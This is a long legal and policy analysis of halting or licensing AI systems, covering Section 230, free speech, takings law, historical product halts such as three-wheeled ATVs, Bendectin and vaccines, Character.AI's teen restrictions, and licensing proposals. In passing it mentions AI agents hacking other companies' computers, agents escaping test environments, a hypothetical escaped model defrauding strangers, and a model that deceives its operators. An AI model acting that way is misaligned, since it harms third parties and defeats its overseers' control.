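Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about his neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but not Meta. If ChatGPT invents the lie, there is no separate author for the neighbor to sue.

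OpenAI could argue that Section 230 protects it because its models' answers come from text that other people wrote. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, this argument is hard to maintain when a model writes something new instead of reproducing a particular passage. The law also doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped create. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Sam Altman appeared to distance AI companies from broad reliance on Section 230, and it has not been central to the injury suits since then.

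The protection might still apply when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but it wouldn't when an agent breaks into a computer, because that isn't publishing.

A developer that calls a chatbot's output its own words loses Section 230 immunity but has a stronger claim that the First Amendment protects the output as its speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that generative features might lose both protections. In August 2026, a federal judge in California held that social media feeds were not the platforms' speech because they reflected users' interests. That case is on appeal, and the judge's reasoning applies poorly to a chatbot that writes new sentences.

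### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court threw out a $500,000 libel verdict, treating a state court's use of tort law as government action. A judge asked to halt a chatbot under public nuisance law must therefore consider whether the order would violate the right to free speech.

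*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free speech group FIRE, makes the developers' case by citing a lawsuit over a mushroom guidebook. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on the book, which misidentified poisonous mushrooms as safe. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because authors afraid of lawsuits might stop sharing useful information. FIRE argues that AI developers would react more drastically, since they can't check every answer in advance and would have to block whole subjects. It concedes that an AI agent acting in the world may deserve different treatment.

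The first important ruling on whether chatbot output is protected speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a Florida teenager's suicide. The company compared its chatbots to video game characters and cited failed lawsuits over an Ozzy Osbourne song and Dungeons & Dragons. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (Courthouse News, 2025) quotes her as "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The headline overstates the ruling, because she left the question open for later in the case, which then settled.

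A less noticed part of her ruling helps developers more. She let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", as the Free Speech Center reported. The company had argued that a court order to change its chatbots would violate that right, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. An order withdrawing ChatGPT from adults would affect millions of people who use it to learn and write, whether or not its output counts as OpenAI's speech.

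TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in *Garcia* that a model's output isn't speech because the model has no human intent and generates text statistically. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) replied that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever the technology. The clinic's argument is fairly good against a developer that claims to be the speaker, but weaker against users, who can learn as much from an answer that nobody intended.

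Even if the output is speech, the Constitution may not protect it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Misleading advertising isn't protected either, so Florida's request about false safety claims is fairly secure against a constitutional challenge. But an order forbidding OpenAI ever to call ChatGPT accurate would also cover true statements.

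The next ruling may come from the suits over the shooting at Florida State University, which OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss. In October, a widow whose husband died in the shooting told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Rules about design and rules about content

A state can avoid much of this dispute by regulating a product's design rather than its content. On June 9, 2026, according to Mondaq, a California judge upheld a multimillion-dollar verdict against Meta and YouTube for harming a child. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the child "regardless of any of the content", and therefore rejected defenses under the First Amendment and Section 230. Meta expects to win on appeal.

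The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, made a similar distinction on October 14. Florida bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain social media platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The state defines those platforms by their features rather than by what people post, so the court treated the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. The state had to show that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and was reasonably tailored to that interest. Strict scrutiny, which usually applies to content-based rules, would have required a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it.

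The court found that Florida's law would probably survive the challenge and let the state enforce it while the case continues. The Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Developments* (2026) notes that the technology groups behind the challenge can keep pursuing it. The state judge in the OpenAI case can consider the decision but is not bound by it. The decision also supports a narrower restriction than the total exclusion of minors that Florida wants in the OpenAI case.

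With chatbots, design and content are harder to separate. A rough test is whether an inspector could enforce the rule without reading the conversation. She could check a daily time limit, or whether the chatbot remembers a child from one day to the next. But she would have to read the conversation to enforce New York's new ban on "flattery or sycophancy", so that ban is more likely to face strict scrutiny.

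### Whether training is speech

Training a model produces numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can read. Developers could still argue that a state can't evade the First Amendment by stopping work on a chatbot before it answers anyone, just as it couldn't ban printing presses to protect a politician from criticism.

Two nuisance cases suggest how a court might respond to a First Amendment challenge to an order halting AI development. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court overturned an order that had closed a newspaper as a nuisance because of its scandalous articles. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent New York from closing an adult bookstore as a nuisance over prostitution on the premises, a reason unrelated to the books it sold.

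An order against training agents that break into other people's computers resembles the one in *Arcara*, while an order against training a model because it might spread dangerous ideas is much closer to the one in *Near*. Florida's motion relies on both hacking and harmful conversations, but the state would do better to base its request about new models on the hacking alone.

Even then, the halt should restrict no more than the danger requires. New York's highest court later protected the bookstore under the state's own constitution, because officials hadn't shown that milder measures, such as arresting the offenders, would fail. OpenAI could likewise propose isolating its test systems instead of stopping all development.

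### What a judge may order and what a legislature may enact

Judges have less freedom than legislatures to restrict speech. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a Florida judge had ordered anti-abortion protesters to stay away from a clinic. The US Supreme Court held that even a content-neutral injunction must burden no more speech than necessary, a stricter test than a similar statute would face. The Court accepted a 36-foot buffer zone around the clinic's entrances but rejected a ban on approaching patients within 300 feet of the clinic without their consent. A judge who excluded minors from ChatGPT would therefore have to explain why age checks and parental consent weren't enough.

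An injunction also has to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. An order not to develop models without "independent third-party guardrails and approval" does not specify who the third party is, what it must check, or when it may refuse.

A legislature can also make new conduct unlawful. Florida's social media law, for example, makes each violation an unfair and deceptive trade practice, with penalties of up to $50,000. The legislature could do the same for testing hacking agents on open networks, which would give the attorney general a clear legal wrong to prove.

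Judges have one advantage over legislatures in that they can deal with a single company after hearing its evidence. A legislature that named OpenAI and halted only its work would be open to the objection that it was punishing the company without a trial. A legislature should instead define the class of systems to be halted.

### Whether the state has to pay for a halt

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), officials had stopped construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to keep the water clear. The landowners argued that this was automatically a taking because they couldn't use their land at all during that time.

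The US Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three. It said courts should consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of restriction the government imposed. The majority reasoned that land regains its value when a moratorium ends, but suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of moratoriums lasting more than a year.

An AI developer can argue that its model won't regain its value after a halt. If a new model would be worth selling for 18 months before better ones replaced it, a one-year halt would use up most of its commercial life. This is a serious objection to a long order against one company, but a weaker one to a halt on a whole class of models, because competitors couldn't release better models either. A developer that can still sell its older models and rent out its computers has kept much of its property.

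Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the state also owes developers no compensation for forbidding a use of property that nuisance law already made unlawful. The Court added that people who deal in goods should expect that new regulation may make their stock worthless, which would weaken a toymaker's claim over unsold talking bears. Even a successful claim would normally bring compensation without ending the halt.

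The state runs a greater risk of owing compensation if it seizes a developer's computers or forces the company to hand over a model, since courts are much more likely to find a taking when property is physically seized. It is less clear whether a judge's order can be a taking. In a 2010 case about Florida beaches, four Supreme Court justices thought a court decision could be one, but no majority ruled on the point.

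### The halts most likely to survive

| Halt | Most serious objection | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Selling talking toys in one state | Burden on interstate commerce | Good after *Ross*, since local manufacturers face the same rule |
| A feature, such as messages urging a child to keep chatting | Speech, if the rule depends on the words | Good if the rule covers when the messages arrive |
| Companion chatbots for minors | Speech, including that of adults who must prove their age | Fairly good, especially with an exception for parental consent |
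| Training or testing hacking agents on open networks | Power over work in other states | Fair for a state that can show danger to its residents |
| ChatGPT for all adults | Users' right to receive speech | Poor |
| All new models, wherever a company develops them | Power over work in other states, and excessive breadth | Poor for one state |

A state can combine the stronger options, for instance by banning sales of companion chatbots to children unless the seller removes certain features. That would do little about a dangerous model that never leaves a laboratory in another state. Congress could halt such work nationwide without facing objections based on interstate commerce or conflicting federal law. It would mainly have to defend the halt against objections about speech and compensation.

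## What happened when liability stopped other products

A halt that courts uphold can still leave the public worse off. In the 1980s, lawsuits or the threat of them ended American sales of three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles and a popular morning sickness drug, and drove several companies out of making childhood vaccines. The vehicles were dangerous and had a good substitute, but the drug and the vaccines were worth keeping.

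### Three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles

An all-terrain vehicle (ATV) is a small off-road machine with a saddle, handlebars and fat tires. In the early 1980s most ATVs had three wheels. *Risk Factors for All-Terrain Vehicle Injuries* (Rodgers and Adler, 2001) reports that emergency rooms treated about 32,000 ATV injuries in 1983 and 106,000 in 1985. About 880 people died on ATVs from 1982 through 1987, roughly half of them under 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Panel Confirms 3-Wheel ATV Ban*.

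Manufacturers of three-wheelers blamed the riders, some of whom had been drunk or had tried hills too steep to climb. But in March 1984 a 15-year-old, Sherry Steier, was crossing a field in a straight line when her three-wheeler flipped forward and crushed her. An engineer working for her family suspected a mechanical failure. Government tests later showed that the machines could buck and roll even at low speeds, before riders knew they were in danger, according to the Sun Journal.

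In December 1987 the government sued the five main sellers of all-terrain vehicles at the request of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. It relied on a statute that lets a court order whatever is necessary to protect the public from an imminently hazardous product. The companies settled the same day. They denied the government's allegations in the *Final Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1988) but agreed to stop selling three-wheelers for ten years, buy back dealers' unsold stock, train buyers, and try to keep adult-size machines from children under 16. Time's *Outlawing A Three-Wheeler* called it unprecedented for the government to end sales of an entire mode of transportation.

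In this case, as in Florida's suit against OpenAI, a public authority asked for a halt, rather than a private plaintiff claiming damages. But Congress had already given courts power over imminent hazards, whereas Florida has to rely on a general consumer protection statute and public nuisance law.

Injuries fell sharply over the next decade. These figures come from the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *All-Terrain Vehicles; Comment Request* (1998):

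| | 1985 | 1989 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100 ATVs in use | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| ATVs with three wheels | Most | 54% | 22% |
| Drivers under 16 | Not given | 23% | 14% |

Rodgers and Adler think the settlement played an important part. They compared 133 injured drivers with 460 uninjured ones and found that driving a three-wheeler roughly tripled the risk of injury, after adjusting for age, experience and other differences. Because there were so few injured drivers, the risk could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.4 times as high.

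However, the halt on sales can't explain most of the fall. About three quarters of it had happened by 1989, when the halt was little more than a year old and over half of all ATVs still had three wheels. If three-wheelers are three times as risky as four-wheelers, the switch to four wheels by 1989 would have cut the injury rate by only 31%, even if every ATV in 1985 had three wheels, but the rate fell by 54%. Publicity, warnings and riders' growing experience probably explain much of the rest. The Sun Journal reports that three-wheelers made up only 6% of sales by the time of the settlement, because the companies had already mostly switched to four-wheelers.

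The best argument for this halt is that riders gave up very little. About three quarters of ATV drivers in 1997 used their machines partly for farming, chores or other work, so a ban on all ATVs would have disrupted that work. Riders could still use four-wheelers, which did most of the same jobs as three-wheelers.

The settlement's main weakness was that it left existing three-wheelers with their owners. A year earlier, the Commission had wanted the companies to buy back those machines, along with four-wheelers bought for children, at a cost of about $1bn. The companies never had to, and at least 821 people have died on three-wheelers since 1989. If the buy-back had prevented half of those deaths, it would have cost about $2.4m per death prevented, not counting the injuries it would also have prevented.

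The four-wheeled substitute was also dangerous. The settlement expired in 1998, and although the companies voluntarily kept three-wheelers off the market, ATV injuries doubled from 54,700 in 1997 to 111,700 in 2001. Levenson (2003), in *All-Terrain Vehicle 2001 Injury and Exposure Studies*, found that driving hours had risen by 50%, but injuries per hour had also risen, by 36%. The Sun Journal argues that the move to four wheels shifted the safety debate away from the machines' design and toward riders' behavior. A halt on companion chatbots could similarly make general-purpose chatbots look safer than they are.

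The age limits worked less well than the halt on three-wheelers. In 1997, 95% of injured children were driving machines too large for their age. *Manufacturer Consent Decrees had Little Effect on All-Terrain Vehicle Injuries in Children*, a summary of a 1998 study by Lynch and colleagues at a Pittsburgh hospital, reports little benefit for children. Nationally, injuries to children under 16 did halve between 1985 and 1997, but children still made up nearly half of those injured.

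Congress later turned the halt into a moratorium that bars anyone from importing or distributing new three-wheelers in the United States until a mandatory safety standard for them takes effect. The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Restrictions on three-wheel ATVs* (2008) and was still in force in February 2026. A moratorium can therefore last almost as long as a prohibition if nobody has much reason to meet the condition for ending it. This does little harm when riders have four-wheelers, but it would be a serious problem for a class of AI systems with no good substitute.

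### Bendectin

Bendectin was a pill for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy that combined an antihistamine with vitamin B6. At its peak, as many as a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took it. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, people began to suspect Bendectin too. Law firms publicized the case against it, and by 1983 its manufacturer, Merrell Dow, faced more than 300 lawsuits. Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, who worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recount this history in *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (2014).

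In 1980 a panel of FDA advisers reviewed 13 studies of whether the drug caused birth defects. Eleven found no link and two suggested a weak one. The panel concluded unanimously that the data as a whole showed no link. The FDA kept calling the drug safe and appeals courts ruled for Merrell Dow (Portland Press Herald, 2013), but the company still withdrew it in 1983.

It withdrew the drug for financial reasons. Insurance cost $10m a year, while Bendectin brought in only $13m, so Merrell Dow had $3m left to make and sell the pills. In the earlier formula, a firm stops when its expected damages, p × q × H, exceed its profit π. That leaves out what a company spends on insurance and on fighting claims that turn out to be false. If D is that cost, the firm stops when

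D + p × q × H > π

Even if the product is harmless and p is zero, the firm will stop if D is greater than π.

Bendectin's withdrawal was a rough test of the plaintiffs' theory that the drug caused birth defects. About 3% of babies have birth defects. If Bendectin had doubled that risk for the quarter of women who took it, the national rate would have been 3.75%, and it would have fallen by a fifth once they stopped. But Slaughter and colleagues report that birth defects were as common in 1985–87 as at the peak of the drug's use. An effect as large as people feared would have been noticed, though a very small one might not have been.

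Hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–80 to 15 or 16 in 1981–87. With about 3.7 million births a year, that is roughly 30,000 more admissions annually. This comparison can't prove that losing the drug caused the whole increase, partly because the later period begins two years before the withdrawal. But an increase is what one would expect after patients stopped taking an effective medicine, first out of fear and then because it had been withdrawn.

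In 2013 the FDA again approved the same combination of ingredients, from another company under the name Diclegis. The agency relied on a new randomized trial as well as the old safety studies.

Regulators had not ordered Bendectin off the market, so they had no order to lift. In 1993 the US Supreme Court decided another Bendectin case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, and told federal judges to check whether expert testimony is scientifically reliable. The ruling made further suits unlikely to succeed, but it was another 20 years before an approved version was available. A judge who halts an AI system by mistake can lift the order within days, but a developer that gives up a product to avoid lawsuits may never bring it back.

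### Childhood vaccines

The vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP, could cause fever and seizures. Many people wrongly concluded that it also caused neurological disorders, according to HHS, the federal health department. Families sued, and their claims in 1984 came to $1.3bn, more than 20 times the value of that year's DTP sales at $2.80 a dose (figures quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business*, 2019).

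Manufacturers had trouble finding insurance, and several stopped making the vaccine. HHS says only one was left by 1984, while NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025) dates this to the end of 1985. The price rose so far that doctors bought less, and shortages followed. The manufacturer Lederle was charging $11.40 a dose by 1986.

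Low profits made manufacturers more likely to leave the market. A vaccine against whooping cough also protects babies who are too young for it, but the manufacturer can't charge those babies' parents for that protection, so it has a reason to stop selling the vaccine long before the vaccine stops being worth having. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about strict liability for chatbots whose answers benefit people other than the developer.

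Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Under the act, a family with a vaccine injury files a claim against the government and does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. According to Sonoran News, the family can then accept the court's decision or reject it and sue the manufacturer. A tax on each dose finances the fund that pays the awards.

Lederle later cut its price to $5.41. With the tax of $4.56, a dose cost $9.97, 13% less than in 1986. The Pink Sheet reported that a Lederle executive credited the compensation program and the fall in lawsuits for every price cut. He had an interest in defending the program, but his explanation fits the timing. The total was still more than three times the 1984 price, so injuries continued to cost money, but manufacturers could now predict how much.

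The vaccine recovered much faster than Bendectin because Congress acted before the last manufacturer left. A similar tax-funded compensation program could keep a useful AI service on the market while compensating people for common, modest injuries. It would do less for rare catastrophes, since nobody knows how large a tax would be needed to cover them.

### Character.AI's withdrawal from teenagers

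On October 29, 2025, Character.AI said it would end open-ended conversations between its chatbots and users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited these conversations to two hours a day and later lowered the limit. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with its characters. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company planned to check ages with its own software and outside tools.

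Character.AI attributed the change to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It told Fortune that regulatory scrutiny was at least part of the reason (*Character.AI bans teen chats amid lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny*). K-12 Dive quotes the company's concern that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If that is right, better filters would not be enough, because the danger lies in open-ended chat itself.

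These statements don't settle how much the lawsuits mattered, because a company defending lawsuits has a reason to play down their influence. The timing suggests the lawsuits mattered a good deal at the start. Character.AI introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors on the day in October 2024 when Sewell Setzer's family filed the *Garcia* suit over his suicide, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

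But Character.AI kept open-ended chat for another year. During that year, more families sued and a judge let *Garcia* go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also describes growing pressure from lawmakers. The lawsuits probably forced the company to start making changes, and officials probably pushed it to go further. These causes cannot be fully separated, because the lawsuits also created much of the publicity that drew officials' attention.

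The suits settled without a verdict, so it is also unclear whether the company made the right choice. The change treated all minors alike, whether the chatbots had harmed or comforted them. The company did phase it in, which was kinder than the overnight freeze the GUARD Act would impose.

News reports from the week Character.AI announced its age limit couldn't show where teenagers would go next. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about the company's age checks and about harms from chatbots more broadly. To find out whether teenagers became safer, researchers would need to measure their use of all chatbots, and any related injuries, before and after November 2025. Character.AI's own record wouldn't be enough, because it would improve even if every teenager had moved to a more dangerous service.

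Character.AI could restore open-ended chat at any time unless a law or settlement forbade it, just as OpenAI could end the voluntary pauses it adopted in 2026.

### Where users go next

Users who move to a substitute take some of the danger with them. If s is the share of users who move, and r is the substitute's danger relative to the halted product, the halt reduces harm only if

s × r < 1

If every three-wheeler driver had switched to a four-wheeler with a third of the risk and driven no more than before, their injuries would have fallen by two thirds.

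A halt on companion chatbots could reduce injuries or increase them, depending on how dangerous the substitutes are. Suppose they cause 100 serious injuries a year among minors, and 80% of those minors would switch to another chatbot. If the other chatbot is half as dangerous, 40 injuries remain. If it is one and a half times as dangerous, injuries rise to 120.

Open-weight models make substitution much easier. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers inside the model, so anyone can download and run a copy. The companies in the ATV settlement left existing three-wheelers with their owners, but those machines wore out, and their share of all ATVs fell from 54% to 22% in eight years. A downloaded model doesn't wear out, and its owner can copy it for a friend in minutes. Users can also remove its safeguards, and no company monitors their conversations for danger.

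Foreign supply creates a similar problem. The government could stop most sales of three-wheelers by dealing with five companies, and customs officers can stop shipments at ports, but neither can easily stop a teenager from using a foreign website. Few teenagers will set up an open-weight model themselves, but a small company abroad could offer one in an app.

The ATV comparison still works fairly well for frontier models, which only a few companies can train. Copying matters less while a model is inside the company, because outsiders have nothing to download. But a halt would protect the public only until a rival caught up. If an American moratorium lasted two years and a foreign developer released an equally capable model after eight months, the moratorium would keep such a model from Americans for at most eight months. After that, they might get most of its benefits from the foreign version,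 but also its dangers, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

This objection is weaker when the danger comes from a developer's own testing. If an American company stops running hacking agents on open networks, those agents can't attack a hospital. A foreign rival's agents still might, but the total number of attacks should fall unless the rival runs more agents in response.

### Signs of a mistaken halt or a missed one

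A court or legislature can stop a product that is worth having, or leave one on the market that isn't. Both mistakes leave evidence, although it may come too late:

| Mistake | What gave it away | What to look for with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a valuable product | Birth defects stayed as common without Bendectin | Suicides don't fall after a chatbot disappears |
| Stopping a valuable product | More pregnant women went to hospital | Hospitals take longer to repair flaws in their software |
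| Stopping a valuable product | Vaccine prices rose and supplies ran short | Developers abandon a useful service while winning their cases |
| Leaving a dangerous product | ATV injuries more than tripled in two years | Attacks by agents rise faster than the use of agents |
| Leaving a dangerous product | A girl driving in a straight line died | Agents do damage although their operators followed the instructions |
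| Leaving a dangerous product | Four-wheelers did the same work with fewer injuries | A safer model does the same work |

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. If suicides don't fall after a chatbot disappears, the chatbot may have been harmless, or teenagers may have moved to an equally harmful one. This doubt didn't arise with Bendectin, because no other approved drug for the same condition replaced it. When a disease takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, a dangerous product can also look safe for most of the time it is on the market.

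Lawsuits are much better at revealing dangerous products than mistaken halts. An injured rider could sue Honda, but a woman who spent a week in hospital because she could not get Bendectin could not sue Merrell Dow for withdrawing it. In the Bendectin trials, nobody had the job of representing women who would need the drug the following year. A judge considering a halt to an AI system should therefore ask for evidence from people who use it and, if the halt goes ahead, order regular reports on what happens to them.

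None of this helps much with catastrophes. The Commission knew of about 600 deaths before it asked for a buy-back of three-wheelers, and nobody should wait for a comparable record from a system that might kill millions at once. And if a halted model never causes a catastrophe, people will disagree about whether the halt prevented one. The best available evidence is smaller failures with the same cause, such as agents escaping from test environments. If these become much rarer during a halt, that is some reason to think the larger danger has fallen too.

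## Moratorium, licensing and prohibition compared

Regulators learned how dangerous three-wheelers were mainly by counting injuries. Licensing would have required manufacturers to show that the machines were safe enough before selling any. A prohibition would have ended sales permanently, even if engineers had later found a safer design. Legislators can take either approach to AI, and the European Union already prohibits some systems.

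### Drug approval

An American company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company normally tests the drug on a few dozen people to look for obvious dangers, then on a few hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands more. It pays for these trials and must prove that the drug is safe and effective. If the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market.

In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already successful in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. While the company was still answering her, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey's requests kept the drug off the American market, whereas damages could only have compensated American families after the harm was done.

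An agency can also be too cautious. Nobody can identify the patients who died while a good drug waited for approval, so officials have more to fear from approving too many drugs than too few.

Licensing AI would be harder in some ways than licensing drugs. A drug keeps the same ingredients and usually treats a few diseases, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, its developer may change it every few weeks, and it may behave better in tests than in actual use. An agency could more easily license a system for one task, such as reading X-rays. The FDA already reviews such software as a medical device.

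### Certificates that change who can sue

Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposes a milder scheme than drug approval. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones, because Scherer feared that this power would stifle innovation. A developer that wanted a certificate would hand over its source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Anyone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win damages. Everyone who developed, sold or operated an uncertified system would be strictly liable.

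Suppose a hospital used uncertified software that missed a patient's tumor. The patient could collect the full damages from the hospital, which would then have to recover the money from the developer. Most hospitals would probably insist on certified software, so the lack of a certificate would work almost like a ban for cautious buyers.

Scherer would have specialists decide whether an AI system is safe, because courts mainly see the cases that went wrong. A jury might hear from a customer who lost money on an AI adviser's bad investment, but not from the thousands who did well. He would leave courts to determine who caused a particular injury, which he thinks they do best.

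The scheme is weakest against the most dangerous systems. In the earlier example, strict liability cost the developer of a potentially catastrophic system only $0.5bn in expectation, less than the $2bn it stood to earn, so it could release the system without a certificate and still expect to profit. Business customers might stay away, but the developer could sell directly to the public. Scherer accepts that regulation as rigorous as drug approval might be necessary if AI poses a catastrophic risk.

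Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes rewarding developers that accept oversight instead of penalizing those that refuse it. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and conduct yearly audits of developers that choose to join. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

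Developers might all choose the most lenient private body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke that body's license, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. Careful developers would have a reason to avoid a lax body. But if one body certified most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

Ball compares AI to the telephone. If a swindler uses the phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He thinks that making developers pay for everything people do with machine intelligence would be like charging them for the harms of civilization itself. This is a good argument against strict liability for every misuse, but the comparison is weak where a developer can refuse to help, because a model may write the swindler's script, while a phone company takes no part in the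 conversation.

He also complains that only about half the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine compensation program. But his plan includes no compensation fund. Someone who lost her savings to a swindler who used a certified model could usually sue only the swindler, who may have spent the money.

The protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from its developer's test environment and starts defrauding strangers. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI over the attack by OpenAI's agents. However, Ball's plan couldn't have stopped OpenAI from running those agents, since a developer that didn't join the plan wouldn't need anyone's approval.

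### A license before release

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose a mandatory license for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, grades students or runs a power grid. A system would be unlawful until its provider showed that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. At present, if hiring software wrongly rejects a woman, she may have to discover the fault and then sue. Under the license, the provider would first have to prove that the software treats women fairly.

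The authority could begin with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people. License fees would help pay for the inspectors. Malgieri and Pasquale would ease the rules for small companies in some cases but not exempt them, because a start-up's software can wrongly fail students just as a large company's can.

They argue that if an authority waits until millions of people depend on a system, withdrawing the system can hurt them. They cite Italy's 2023 orders against ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, after which some users reported distress. They think the orders were justified, but that Italy should not have had to choose between leaving a bad system in place and withdrawing it from people who relied on it. The Replika evidence is weaker than they suggest, because one of the news reports they cite is about users who missed its erotic role-play,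 a feature the company had removed. But the general argument is sound, especially for companion chatbots.

The five proposed licensing requirements don't fit frontier models well. A model could be secure, accurate, fair and easy to correct, and still help someone design a pathogen. Only "appropriateness" might exclude it, and officials would have very little guidance on how to apply that word. A license for frontier models would need separate tests for dangerous abilities, with a stated standard for passing.

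Licensing also raises a free speech problem, since American courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people ask permission before speaking. Malgieri and Pasquale compare their license to a parade permit, which a city can require to keep its streets safe. That comparison works for an agent that operates a computer but less well for a chatbot, because a city can't refuse a parade permit over what the marchers plan to say.

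The order Florida has requested against new OpenAI models is closer to licensing than to a moratorium, because each model would need outside approval and the requirement would have no end date other than the end of the case. A legislature could achieve the same result with an agency, a published standard and deadlines, all of which the order lacks.

### A Senate bill that tests without approving

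In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that comes close to a licensing law. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system.

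The bill makes testing compulsory but, unlike a licensing system, does not require a model to pass before release. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model deceives its operators, and release the model the next day. The department would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

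A developer that broke the rules would pay a fine of at least $1m a day. The minimum comes to $365m a year, which wouldn't deter a company from releasing a model that earned it $2bn a year. The ban on release also doesn't cover internal use, so a developer could keep running agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, as long as it took part in the program.

Hawley and Blumenthal had gone further in 2023, when they proposed that an independent body license advanced AI. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, from the youth group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, backs a similar federal system, with the strictest checks for the most capable models. The later bill is a reasonable way for the department to find out which checks would work, but the public would bear the danger of new models in the meantime.

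### What Europe prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI outright. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists the eight practices that became unlawful in February 2025. For example, employers may not use webcams to detect their workers' emotions, and nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting people's pictures from the internet. The list also covers AI toys designed to encourage potentially harmful behavior in children.

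Most of these bans cover particular uses of a system, so the public loses little from them. A company can still use image recognition to find cracks in a bridge. Some bans also have exceptions. For example, police generally may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public, but they may do so to prevent a specific terrorist threat.

The maximum fine is €35m or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with €20bn of revenue could have to pay €1.4bn.

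The bans have no end date, but the Commission must consider each year whether the list needs changing. Legislators have already added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which the act has prohibited since December 2, 2026.

The new ban became law quickly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it, and the Council, which represents the member states, first proposed it in March 2026. Parliament and the Council agreed on it in May as part of a package that the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents mainly as help for businesses. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) dates the publication of the final law to July 24. The time from the Council's first draft to enforcement is nine months,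 which is less than most lawsuits take to reach a verdict.

Under the May agreement, companies may not sell a system made to create such images or one without reasonable safety measures to prevent them, and nobody may use a system to make them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026).

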